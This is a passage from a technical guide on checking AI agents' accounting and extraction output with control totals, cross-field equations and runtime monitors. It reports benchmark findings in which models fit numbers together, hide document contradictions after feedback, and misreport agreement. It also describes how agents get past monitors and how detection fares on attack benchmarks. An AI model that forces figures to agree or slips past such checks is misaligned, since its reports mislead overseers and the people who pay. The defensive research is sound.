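| The second payment goes missing and the third appears twice | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The first two suppliers receive each other's amounts | Missed | Missed | Missed |

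The last error goes undetected because none of the totals connects a supplier with an amount. A program can compute such a total by multiplying each supplier number by its amount and summing the products. The exchange would change that sum by 9,864,900. If the recipient has a full second copy of the batch, comparing the two copies record by record is simpler and catches more errors.

Control totals are a simple defense against truncated results, which the learned checks in Outcome Monitors never caught. If the data source sends a row count, the harness can compare it with the number of rows received.

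A hash total also catches the duplicated line in the invoice example. The net amount is unchanged, but the quantities add up to 6 instead of 4. If the warehouse counted 4 units on delivery, the harness can detect the mistake.

### When the same model writes both records

All these devices work best when errors in the two records are independent. Suppose two clerks each misread 1% of amounts. If they work separately, they will both misread the same amount only once in 10,000, and even then they will often write down different numbers. If the second clerk copies from the first, comparing the records finds none of the first clerk's mistakes, because both records contain them.

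If an agent posts both sides of an entry, the entry can balance even when the amount is wrong. An agent that has misread an invoice total as 1,404.00 will probably use that figure for both the debits and the credit. If the agent calculates a control total from its own list of payments, the total checks only the addition. To catch errors in the list itself, the harness has to take the total from the source before the model handles the data.

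Check digits also lose some of their value with AI agents, because there is no reason to expect a model's errors to follow the pattern that Verhoeff found in clerks, whose mistakes depended partly on memory and sound. They still catch any error in a single digit, whoever makes it, but they can't catch a complete, valid number that a model has taken from the wrong search result. If a model invents numbers at random, a Luhn digit catches nine out of ten and the IBAN check catches 96 out of 97.

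*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests month-end bookkeeping at invented companies, and one of its tasks shows how two records can share an omission. The model Muse Spark 1.1 had to compare a law firm's list of costs paid on behalf of clients with the corresponding general ledger account. Both showed a balance of $0.00, and the model reported that they agreed. But both were missing $23,500 in contract attorney fees, which the firm had recorded as an expense instead of in the account for client costs (an error of principle). The model had found the bills but had not opened the document with instructions for recording them, and it took the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting.

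Using a second model to write the other record may not be enough. Benchek and colleagues examined 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models and found that different models had made some of the same mistakes. On one task, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of a new lease as the total for the whole company. On another, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both posted a wrong cost difference taken from the same source. The paper does not report how often this happens, but two models that read the same misleading document are not independent.

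None of the 74 failures was mainly a mistake in using a tool. Between 59% and 79% of each model's failures were reasoning errors, such as choosing the wrong basis for a calculation. Many such errors would leave debits and credits equal. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria, and no model solved more than 2.6% of the tasks in all eight attempts. These scores probably understate how well models do ordinary bookkeeping, because the researchers selected tasks on which earlier models did badly.

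### What models do when the books disagree

A bookkeeper who can't find why two totals differ may be tempted to enter a "plug", an amount with no supporting document that makes them agree. This hides the error without correcting it. In terms of the linear rule, the plug is the last field, chosen so that c·e = 0.

Uncorrected errors can grow quickly, because each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. In 2025, Penrose published AccountingBench, which tests whether models can close the books of a real software company over a year. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Later, they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before working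 out what the source data meant, then struggled to correct the mistakes. Once errors had accumulated, the models stopped trying to fix them, which led to more errors.

The test covered one company and used models that are now old, so the 15% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The way the errors built up is still a reason for fail-fast design. If the harness stops the agent at the first month that does not match the bank statement, the next month starts from correct bank balances.

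*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a program points out a disagreement between a model's bookkeeping entries and its balance sheet. Six models read bundles of invoices, bank statements and other documents, then wrote the entries and a balance sheet. The researchers compared each balance sheet with the one implied by the model's own entries. DeepSeek Chat's entries implied the correct balance sheet in 47.3% of cases, but the balance sheet it reported was correct in only 6.7%.

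The balance sheets could agree with the books even when the books were wrong. Grok 4.3 had a smaller gap between the two, but it had submitted only 40% of the expected entries, so its balance sheets agreed with incomplete books. Gemini 3 Flash left out 1,033 entries and added 584 that should not have been there. A trial balance does not reveal missing or extra entries if each entry balances by itself.

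Three models then had one chance to revise. The harness calculated a balance sheet from the entries and listed where the reported one differed, for example that current assets were $48,500 in the report but $51,300 according to the entries. It did not reveal the correct answer. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

The same feedback made the models worse at detecting contradictory documents. The researchers had planted a contradiction in some bundles, such as two different closing balances for one bank account. The right response was to report the contradiction and submit no balance sheet. With feedback, the share of contradictions that the models identified correctly fell by 52 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash. Only 23 bundles contained a contradiction, so the smallest drop amounts to three bundles and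 could be chance, but the largest amounts to twelve. Tumpati and colleagues explain that a list of differences leads a model to make the numbers agree when it should report a problem with the documents.

The wording of a failed check's message therefore matters here, as it does for a gate. The message should let the agent report that the documents conflict, and the harness should send that report to a person. The harness can also reject any adjusting entry that cites no source document, which blocks the simplest kind of plug. But a citation alone is weak evidence. In one part of the test, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents, and an instruction to cite carefully lowered this by only 1.4 percentage points. The harness would also have to confirm that the cited document supports the entry.

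## Consistency rules between the fields of a model's output

A cross-field rule is a condition that relates two or more fields of one record, such as net plus tax equals total on an invoice. An invoice contains its own control totals because it lists the line amounts, net amount, tax and total separately. After a model reads an invoice, the harness can use these totals to check whether the extracted amounts are consistent.

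Two tests that look similar to consistency rules are the range check, which compares one field with fixed limits, and the source comparison, which searches the document's text for the value the model returned. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a system that first compares each value with the source and then applies cross-field rules. Three wrong totals for the 1,440.00 invoice show that the two steps catch different errors.

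| Total in the record | Range check | Source comparison | Net + tax = total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,404.00 (the model swapped two digits) | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 1,200.00 (the model copied the net amount) | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 1,320.00 (the model calculated net, tax and total from a misread line) | Passes | Fails | Passes |

A source comparison can also look for the value next to a label such as "Total:", which would catch the second error.

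### From databases to single outputs

Database designers have long written rules of this kind. *Automatic Data Repair* (2023) defines a functional dependency, written X → A, as a rule that the values of the fields X determine the value of field A in every record. If a supplier number determines a bank account, two invoices from one supplier must show the same account.

A denial constraint is more general. It lists conditions that must never hold together. *HoloClean* (2017), a program that repairs faulty data, expresses the rule that a postal code determines a city as follows:

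for all records s and t: not (s.zip = t.zip and s.city ≠ t.city)

Each condition in HoloClean compares two values, or a value and a constant. It can forbid a due date earlier than the invoice date, but it cannot express a sum such as net plus tax. Also, denial constraints only forbid things, so an empty database satisfies any set of them, as *Prioritized Repairing and Consistent Query Answering in Relational Databases* (2009) observes. A model that returns an empty record would pass for the same reason.

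Engineers later applied such rules to the data that feeds machine learning. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain in speed or accuracy. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built at Amazon, now known as Deequ, in which users write "unit tests" for a dataset. Tests for a video service's logs might require that every row has a customer number and that viewing starts before it ends. The system can also warn users when the number of new rows is more than three standard deviations from its earlier average.

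The tests that apply to each row also work on a single model output. They include comparisons of two fields and conditional rules, such as "if the product is a T-shirt, the size is S, M or L". Tests on averages or proportions don't work, because a single output has no distribution. Some tests on whole datasets work if the harness keeps a history of outputs. For example, the harness can check that an invoice number is unique by searching for it in earlier invoices.

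*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) moved the checks from a model's input to its output. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious an error seems to be, where 0 means no sign of an error. In a self-driving car, for instance, the function can count the objects that one model detected with a laser sensor but another model missed in the camera image. If the count is above 0, at least one of the models is wrong.

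Kang and colleagues wrote six assertions for television news, traffic video, driving and heart recordings, each in at most 60 lines of code. They inspected 50 random alarms from each assertion and found that 88% to 100% were real model errors, depending on the assertion. In the traffic video, some of these errors were among the model's most confident detections, so a monitor that flagged only low-confidence detections would have missed them. The inspection did not measure how many errors raised no alarm.

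### Equations and dates on the invoice

Suppose the invoice in the running example also has a date of 3 November, a due date of 3 December and payment terms of 30 days. The harness can then test six rules:

1. On each line, quantity × unit price = amount.
2. The line amounts add up to the net amount.
3. Net × tax rate = tax.
4. Net + tax = total.
5. The due date is later than the invoice date.
6. The due date is the invoice date plus the payment terms.

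The last rule catches some errors that the fifth misses. If the invoice prints November 3 and December 3 as 03/11 and 03/12, a model that reads the month first records March 11 and March 12. These dates are in the right order but one day apart instead of 30.

Many invoices need longer equations. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the total as the subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount. With rule 4 as written, the harness would reject an invoice that subtracts a discount after tax.

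Here is what the six rules do with five problems:

| Problem | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the total | Total of 1,404.00 | Rule 4 fails |
| The model records the wrong currency | USD instead of EUR | All pass |
| The model swaps quantity and unit price | 200 units at 3.00 | All pass |
| The model misreads a line and recalculates the rest | Second line 500.00, net 1,100.00, tax 220.00, total 1,320.00 | All pass |
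| The supplier printed a wrong total, and the model copied it correctly | Total of 1,450.00 | Rule 4 fails (false alarm) |

The wrong currency passes because the equations hold in any unit. They would also hold if the model dropped every decimal point, making all the amounts a hundred times too large. The swap passes because 3 × 200 equals 200 × 3, but a comparison with the purchase order would reveal it.

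In the fourth case, the model has made the numbers agree, so both sides of each equation depend on the same misreading. Prompts may encourage this. The prompt in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) told models that the gross total equals net plus tax, so that they would not confuse the two amounts. It also asked for every amount exactly as printed. But if a model uses the formula to fill in a number it can't read, the harness can't use the same formula to check that number.

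The false alarm is still useful to the company, which probably wants to query the invoice before paying it. Lonkar notes that the inconsistency behind a failed equation may be in the document itself. Comparing the record with the source helps to show whether the model or the document is wrong. If every number in the record appears beside its label on the page, the mistake is probably the supplier's, and the harness should send the invoice to a person. A retry could lead the model to change a total that it had read correctly.

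### How much difference to allow

Exact equality is sometimes too strict because of rounding. Suppose a supplier sells three items at 9.99 each with 20% tax. Tax on each item rounds to 2.00, for a total of 6.00, but tax on the sum of 29.97 rounds to 5.99. Both methods are reasonable, but a rule that requires exact equality would reject one of them.

*Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2025) accepts a relative difference of 0.5% between the two sides of an equation. For this invoice's total of 1,440.00, the tolerance is 0.005 × 1,440.00 = 7.20. If the model misreads the total as 1,446.00, the error of 6.00 is within the tolerance and rule 4 passes. On an invoice for 100,000.00, the same tolerance would hide an error of 500.00.

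Rounding errors don't grow in this way. Each rounded amount is off by at most half a cent, so the largest possible difference depends on how many amounts the supplier rounded. A fixed tolerance of a few cents would suit this invoice better. Lonkar also recommends comparing amounts in decimal arithmetic, because the binary numbers that many programs use by default can't represent 0.10 exactly.

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) measured how much a loose tolerance weakens error detection. Panda took the financial statements of 43 large American companies and changed one value in each test case, usually by 0.5% to 20%. A program then tested 15 accounting relationships.

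| Tolerance | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 52.8% |
| 1% | 38.6% |
| 5% | 21.5% |
| 20% | 3.7% |

With the strictest tolerance, the size of an error had little effect on whether the program caught it. The program caught a change if the value appeared in one of the relationships it checked, and missed it otherwise. It found every error in the links between statements, such as a net income that differed between two statements, but only 14.2% of the inconsistencies between years.

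The program raised no false alarms at any tolerance, but this is weak evidence for real use, because Panda had prepared the correct statements so that all 15 relationships held exactly. When Panda extended it to 30 relationships, the program caught every error but also rejected every correct statement. One added rule equated capital expenditure with all the cash spent on investing. A rule like this fails on correct data because it omits the other parts of the total, such as acquisitions, which were missing from the data.

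Language models had the same difficulty. Panda gave them a checklist of relationships to examine, and nine of 14 complete runs reported errors in at least 95% of the correct statements. One run raised no false alarms, and that model found 79.0% of the errors in a more realistic version of the test with rounded numbers.

### What arithmetic rules add to extraction

Hemmer and colleagues measured the effect of cross-field rules separately from other checks. They had models extract up to 53 fields from receipts in two public collections, CORD and SROIE. The first filter required valid syntax, the second required every value to appear word for word in the scanned text, and the third applied the cross-field equations. Ministral-8B, a small model they had trained on correct extractions, had the best results.

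The published percentages are enough to calculate the effect of the equations alone. The table gives approximate numbers per 100 receipts and counts an extraction as correct only if all its fields are right.

| | CORD | SROIE |
|---|---|---|
| Extractions that reached the equations | 100 | 61 |
| Wrong extractions among them | 26 | 49 |
| Wrong extractions that the equations rejected | 12 | 14 |
| Correct extractions that the equations rejected | 3 | Fewer than 1 |

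The equations caught a little under half of the wrong extractions in one collection and under a third in the other, while rejecting few correct ones. They could not catch every error, since no equation covers a misspelled item name. Of the extractions that passed every filter, 83.5% were fully correct in CORD but only 25.3% in SROIE, whose receipts have more complicated taxes and more unrelated text.

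Hemmer and colleagues applied the equations to hand-corrected labels to see how often they reject correct data. About 4% of the receipts still broke a rule, most often because the program misread a comma or period when converting text to a number. Some receipts showed a discount only as a percentage, which the schema could not represent. Others were partly illegible, and a few contained arithmetic errors.

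Jin and colleagues found much less benefit from rules. Their program uses three groups of signals, called perception, layout and validation, to estimate whether each extracted field is correct. Perception covers whether the text is legible and whether a separate text-recognition program read the same value. Layout covers whether the value is where that field usually appears on similar documents. Validation covers formats, check digits and arithmetic, and whether a second model returned the same value.

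Using all three groups of signals, the program separated correct from incorrect fields with an AUROC of at least 0.91 (guessing gives 0.5), compared with 0.55 to 0.74 for the models' own stated confidence. Layout accounted for 49% of the influence on the program's estimates, perception for 39%, and validation for the remaining 12% or so. The rules' share is smaller still, because the validation group also includes agreement with the second model, which was one of the more influential signals. These percentages measure how strongly the signals moved the estimates, not how many errors would get through without the rules.

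Jin and colleagues explain that the errors in their data were well formed and that the documents contained no identifiers with check digits. In one case, a model confused the sender of a document with its recipient, and in another it gave the time of printing as the date of issue. Equations cannot check a company name, and only five of the 19 fields in their main invoice collection were amounts. Hemmer and colleagues used a schema made up mostly of numbers, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

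The combined signals would let a company approve between 49% and 72% of fields automatically if it accepted errors in up to 10% of them. That error rate is far too high for payments. At a 5% limit, the share fell to 28% on the collection of real invoices.

### Rules that the harness cannot evaluate

Rules 3 and 4 can't be checked if a record has no tax amount. Hemmer and colleagues calculate a missing field from the others where possible, and skip an equation if one of its fields is still missing. A calculated total always satisfies the equation that produced it, so that equation can't reveal an error.

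This makes it easy for a sparse record to pass. When Pixtral-12B, a larger model, was tested without special training, 44 of its extractions per 100 CORD receipts passed every filter, but only two of those 44 were fully correct. Hemmer and colleagues observe that when a model extracts only a few fields, the rest are calculated, whereas each additional field it reads is another chance to break a rule. They therefore also require at least one line item and either a net or a gross total.

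*An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing* (Massoli, 2026) gives each comparison of survey answers one of three outcomes: satisfied, violated or not evaluated. Separate rules require an answer to each question that applies. For an invoice, the harness can likewise record which equations it skipped and block payment if rule 4 is among them.

### Finding the wrong field

A single failed equation shows only that something is wrong. When several equations share fields and exactly one field is wrong, the pattern of failures usually identifies that field. For example, net appears in rules 2, 3 and 4, while the total appears only in rule 4.

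| Wrong field | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity or unit price | Fails | | | |
| Line amount | Fails | Fails | | |
| Net | | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Tax rate | | | Fails | |
| Tax | | | Fails | Fails |
| Total | | | | Fails |

When the total is 1,404.00, only rule 4 fails, which suggests that the total is wrong. The rules can't distinguish a wrong quantity from a wrong unit price, because both fields appear only in rule 1.

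Statistical offices use a general version of this method to correct surveys. As Massoli explains, the approach Fellegi and Holt published in 1976 looks for the smallest set of fields that can be changed to satisfy every rule. It can give more weight to fields that are usually reliable, so that it changes them less readily. This search can take a very long time for large sets of rules, but an invoice has few enough fields that a program can try changing each one alone and then each pair.

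A repair has to change at least one field in every failed rule, but the change can make another rule fail. With the total at 1,404.00, a program could repair rule 4 by changing the tax to 204.00, since 1,200.00 + 204.00 = 1,404.00. But 204.00 is not 20% of 1,200.00, so rule 3 would fail. The program therefore has to test the whole record again after each proposed change.

The method assumes that a few small errors are more likely than many. *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization*, published by Statistics Canada, addresses errors that affect several fields at a time. Language models can produce such errors when they calculate. Suppose a model reads the lines correctly but misreads the net amount as 1,020.00, then calculates a tax of 204.00 and a total of 1,224.00. Only rule 2 fails, because the lines add up to 1,200.00. The correct repair changes the net, tax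 and total. But a program can satisfy every rule by changing just two fields, giving the first line a unit price of 140.00 and an amount of 420.00, so a search for the fewest changes would alter a correct line and keep three wrong numbers.

Statistics Canada's *Error Localization* describes a tool that selects fields in this way and marks them for replacement with estimates. An estimate may be good enough for a national average, but a company has to pay the actual amount, so the harness should use the selected fields to decide which part of the page the model or a person rereads. In Panda's tests, the rules pointed to the right field in only 62.6% of the errors they detected.

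Tables with several columns can narrow the search for an error further. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (Aggarwal, Kulkarni et al., 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to read the finances of the Indian state of Karnataka, which fill more than 1,000 pages. The documents print totals at each level of a hierarchy, and the program compared each total with the sum of its parts. In one case, it reported a failure on page 3, in the row "Total 09". The accounts for 2018–19 and the budget for 2020–21 added up, but the original and revised budgets for 2019–20 did not, so a person had to check only two of the four columns.

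### Records that agree and are wrong

Across the seven volumes, 1,952 of 2,311 such checks passed, or 84%. Sums matched their printed totals in 80% of cases, while figures that appeared in two separate tables matched in 96%. Sums may fail more often because one misread item is enough to cause a mismatch. Aggarwal and colleagues had no correct copy of the data, so these rates measure agreement, and the share of correctly read numbers could be higher or lower. The consistency checks in *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025), which one extraction program passed 93% of the time and another 80%, also measure agreement.

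Schelter and colleagues distinguish syntactic accuracy (a value is one of those permitted) from semantic accuracy (it matches the real world). If a product is red but its color field contains "blue", the value is accurate only in the first sense. Equations restrict a record more than a list of colors does, but they still allow many wrong records. The invoice in the example contains ten numbers: two quantities, two unit prices, two line amounts, the net amount, the tax rate, the tax and the total. Rules 1 to 4 give five equations, because rule 1 applies to both lines. Someone could choose any quantities, unit prices and tax rate, calculate the other five numbers, and the record would pass.

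An output can satisfy every consistency rule and still be wrong, which matters more when a system selects outputs because they pass. Hemmer and colleagues had Pixtral-12B read each CORD receipt 16 times with random variation and kept an extraction that satisfied every filter, if there was one. Out of every 100 receipts, the number with a passing extraction rose from 44 to 83, but the number with a fully correct one rose only from 2 to 3.

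The harness needs other evidence to check the five open numbers. The purchase order gives the quantities and unit prices, and a table of tax rates gives the fifth number. If all five match, the equations determine the line amounts, the net amount, the tax and the total. The harness must also compare the currency with the order, and only a warehouse count can confirm that the supplier delivered the goods.

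## Rules about the order of actions

An agent can break a rule when each step looks permissible on its own. Suppose a manager approves an invoice for 1,440.00, and the supplier then sends a corrected version with different goods but the same total. The agent updates the record and pays. A check of only the current state would find an approved amount of 1,440.00 and allow the payment, although the manager never approved the new goods. The agent needed a second approval after the change and before the payment.

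The result of a run may not reveal such a mistake. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent reached the same correct answer to a question about code through different tool calls. To check the tool calls as well as the answer, the harness has to keep a trace, which is an ordered record of the agent's actions and their results. A monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports when the agent breaks a rule.

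Computer scientists call this method runtime verification. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2009) compares it with testing and with model checking, which examines every possible run of a model of the system. Model checking is hard to apply to an agent because nobody has an accurate model of what a language model will do next. A runtime monitor doesn't need such a model because it checks only the run in progress.

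### A rule that needs one bit of memory

Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually", "once" and "since" to ordinary logic. Past-time temporal logic uses only the words that look back, so a monitor can evaluate a rule at every event without waiting for later ones. The rule for the invoice is:

pay → (no change since approval)

The part in brackets means that somebody approved the invoice at some point and that nobody has changed it after that. Call this condition S. There are two ways for S to be true after an event. Either the event is itself an approval, or the approval came earlier. In the second case, S was already true before the event, and the event is not a change. This gives the update rule:

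S now = approval now, or (S before and no change now)

S starts as false. Here is the monitor's work on a trace of six events:

| | Event | S after the event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent records the invoice | False | |
| 2 | The manager approves it | True | |
| 3 | The agent changes the goods | False | |
| 4 | The agent tries to pay | False | Violation |
| 5 | The manager approves it again | True | |
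| 6 | The agent pays | True | Allowed |

The monitor stores one bit and updates it once per event, so it never has to reread the trace, however long the run is. A gate could enforce the same rule if the approval were deleted from the database whenever the invoice changed, but then every program that can change an invoice would have to delete the approval.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same operator in a rule for an agent that controls a building. The agent may set a temperature above 28 degrees only if somebody has switched maintenance mode on and nobody has switched it off since.

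In the example, the harness should block the payment at event 4 and still allow the one at event 6. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, points out that this requires distinguishing attempts from effects. The monitor should test whether the current attempt is allowed, given what has actually happened. If it instead tests whether the agent has ever attempted a forbidden payment, the result stays true after event 4, and a harness that blocks whenever the result is true will never pay the invoice. Clearing the monitor's memory after each rejection does not solve this, because it could also delete valid approvals. A rule against paying twice must also count only completed payments, or the blocked attempt at event 4 would make event 6 look like a second payment.

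### One bit for each invoice

If the monitor kept a single bit for all invoices, an approval of invoice 17 would let the agent pay invoice 18. The rule therefore has to begin "for every invoice i", and the monitor needs a separate bit for each invoice. It can store these bits as a list of the invoices for which S is true. An approval adds an invoice to the list and a change to the invoice removes it, so unapproved invoices take up no memory.

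Ferrando tested what happens without this separation. An agent handled computer incidents and could report an incident only after somebody had approved that report. Across seven short scenarios, the agent tried to send two permissible reports and six forbidden ones. With a separate memory for each incident, the system blocked all six forbidden reports and allowed both permissible ones. When Ferrando removed the incident numbers from the monitor's input, an approval for incident A let through a report on incident B. When the monitor received only the reporting service's events, it had no record of the approvals, which happened elsewhere, and blocked both permissible reports.

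Ferrando states the general rule that if two traces look the same to a monitor but require different answers, no monitor with that input can always be right. A better rule language doesn't help, because the information is missing from the input.

For a rule with a time limit, the monitor must store a time instead of a bit. In one rule by Kekatos and colleagues, an agent may export data only if the owner consented within the last 24 hours. Their monitor allowed an export 12 hours after consent, reported a violation at 48 hours, and allowed another export 10 hours after the owner consented again. Ferrando's main example counts events instead of hours, and an approval expires after six events. If a programmer later filters out events that seem irrelevant, the monitor counts fewer events between approval and action and can treat an expired approval as valid.

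### "Never" and "eventually"

A safety property, such as the rule about changed invoices, requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property, such as "The agent eventually pays every approved invoice", requires that something good eventually happens.

A monitor checking a rule about the order of actions sees only part of the run. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, therefore uses three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. A verdict of true or false must hold however the run continues; otherwise the verdict is inconclusive.

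| Rule | Can become false during the run | Can become true during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay without a current approval | Yes | No |
| Eventually pay invoice 17 | No | Yes |
| Eventually pay every approved invoice | No | No |

One forbidden payment permanently breaks the first rule, because no later event can undo it. But the agent might still pay invoice 17 at the next step, however long it has been waiting. The result for the last rule stays inconclusive even when the agent has paid every invoice, since the manager might approve another one.

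In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) translate each rule into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as events arrive. When an event requires a response, the rule stays pending until the response comes, and it fails if the session ends first.

Schneider showed in 2000 that a mechanism that can only watch a run and stop it can enforce only safety properties, and Xiao and colleagues build on this result. Such a mechanism has to stop the run before an action that would break the rule for good. No single action does this to a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happens. If an agent must make a payment, for example, stopping the run before it pays guarantees that the payment never happens.

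Programmers can often replace a liveness property with a safety property that is nearly as useful. They can add a deadline, such as "no approved invoice stays unpaid for more than 30 days". A monitor can detect a violation on day 31, but stopping the agent then won't get the invoice paid. Programmers can also restrict how the run may end. Until the task is complete, the system in *MENTOR* (2026) blocks the call an agent uses to declare itself finished. For the invoices, this would enforce "never finish while an approved invoice is unpaid". An agent can get stuck without breaking this rule, so the harness also needs a step limit.

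### Rule languages for agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, a money transfer can trigger a rule that checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider.

In tests with a simulated household robot, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. Without it, the robot had completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With AgentSpec, the robot's success rate on harmless tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. For an agent that writes and runs code, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run in response to risky instructions. Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless.

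When an action triggers a rule, AgentSpec's check reads the current state and the proposed action. This is enough for many rules about sequences, provided the state contains the relevant history. For the robot rule against pouring water on a laptop, the check needs only the object the robot is about to pour onto. For the invoice rule, the programmer would have to write code to maintain S.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system whose rule language includes the order of actions. A rule can require one tool call to come before or after another and can compare the two calls' arguments. For example, a rule for an online shop can let the agent look up an order only if it has already identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer.

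A "before" rule alone would not catch the change to the invoice, because it requires only that an approval happened at some earlier point, which is still true at event 4 of the example. But Agent-C's rules can also check the current state. A programmer could number each version of the invoice, record that number with the approval, and require it to match the current version's number.

Agent-C checks a call while the model is still writing it:

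1. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and Agent-C checks each argument's type.
2. Agent-C reads the facts that the rules need from the tools' data.
3. It combines the trace, the new call and the rules into one logical formula.
4. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, determines whether any continuation of the run could satisfy every rule.
5. If none could, Agent-C deletes the call and has the model write another.

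Because of step 4, Agent-C can reject a call before any rule has been broken. For example, if one rule requires the agent to close every file it opens and another forbids closing a certain file, the solver finds that opening that file would make it impossible to follow both rules.

The method needs access to the probabilities of the model's next words. For models that run on another company's servers, Agent-C instead checks each call once it is complete and prompts the model again if the call breaks a rule. With one small model, this cruder version lowered the success rate in retail tasks from 42.1% to 36.5% and used two-thirds more output tokens.

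Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark used in the tests of gates. They measured conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and utility, the share in which it also completed the task.

| Model and domain | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility alone | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
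| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The perfect conformance is expected, because Agent-C enforces the same policy that the test measures. It confirms that the software works, but not that the written rules cover everything the shop or airline wants. The utility figures are more informative. Strict enforcement did not reduce the number of completed tasks, and it roughly doubled that number for Qwen3-32B. The stronger models gained much less, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain of 1.5 percentage points on the airline tasks barely exceeded the margin of error.

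With AgentSpec, Qwen3-32B reached 84.1% conformance and 37.4% utility in the retail tasks. In the airline tasks, its conformance was 79.3%, but its utility was 38.7%, slightly higher than with Agent-C. These results depend partly on how well Kamath and colleagues translated the policy into AgentSpec's language. Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds per task with Agent-C, compared with 333 without protection.

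*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, includes less encouraging evidence on utility. In one study on τ-bench, a program blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues stress that this finding rests on a single study. Agent-C may have avoided the problem because its rules covered the whole policy and left fewer unsafe routes.

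### Combining several monitors

No single rule language suits every check. A temporal formula works well for requiring a recent approval but is clumsy for searching a report for passwords. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, therefore lets monitors use different languages and gives each monitor only the data it needs. The system converts every verdict to permit, reject, inconclusive or error, and can block an action if any required monitor rejects it.

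Ferrando tested two monitors together on an agent that handles computer incidents. A temporal monitor allowed a repair only if there had been an approval within the last six steps and a backup within the last three. It also rejected reports that other code had labeled secret. The second monitor, written in ordinary code, checked each report's destination and searched its text for a secret key.

| Active monitors | Forbidden actions carried out (of 6) | Permissible actions blocked (of 28) |
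|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed a report to a forbidden destination and a secret report with the wrong label. The report monitor missed the two repairs without a valid approval. A script chose all the actions, and Ferrando designed the scenarios around these rules, so the results do not predict how often a real agent would get past the monitors. Speed is unlikely to be a problem, since eight simple monitors added less than a millisecond to a tool call.

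Ferrando also lists what must be true before blocking can guarantee that no forbidden action takes effect. Every action must pass through the check. A payment would bypass it if the agent reached the bank through a second program that the harness doesn't control. The monitor must reject every forbidden action, and a rejection or a crash must stop the action. The system must also handle actions one at a time, or another action could change the situation between the check and the effect.

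### Formal monitors and keyword rules

Kekatos and colleagues tested temporal monitoring by replaying recorded runs from existing security benchmarks, in which someone tries to make an agent do harm, often through text the agent reads while working. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one class of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, spending money, sending data out or changing a device. They checked the rules with MonPoly, an established monitor for temporal logic.

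On AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, travel and office tasks, at least one rule raised an alarm in 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o. On STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from individually harmless steps, the rate was 71.8%. But the rules also raised an alarm in 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, they raised an alarm in 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the harmless runs.

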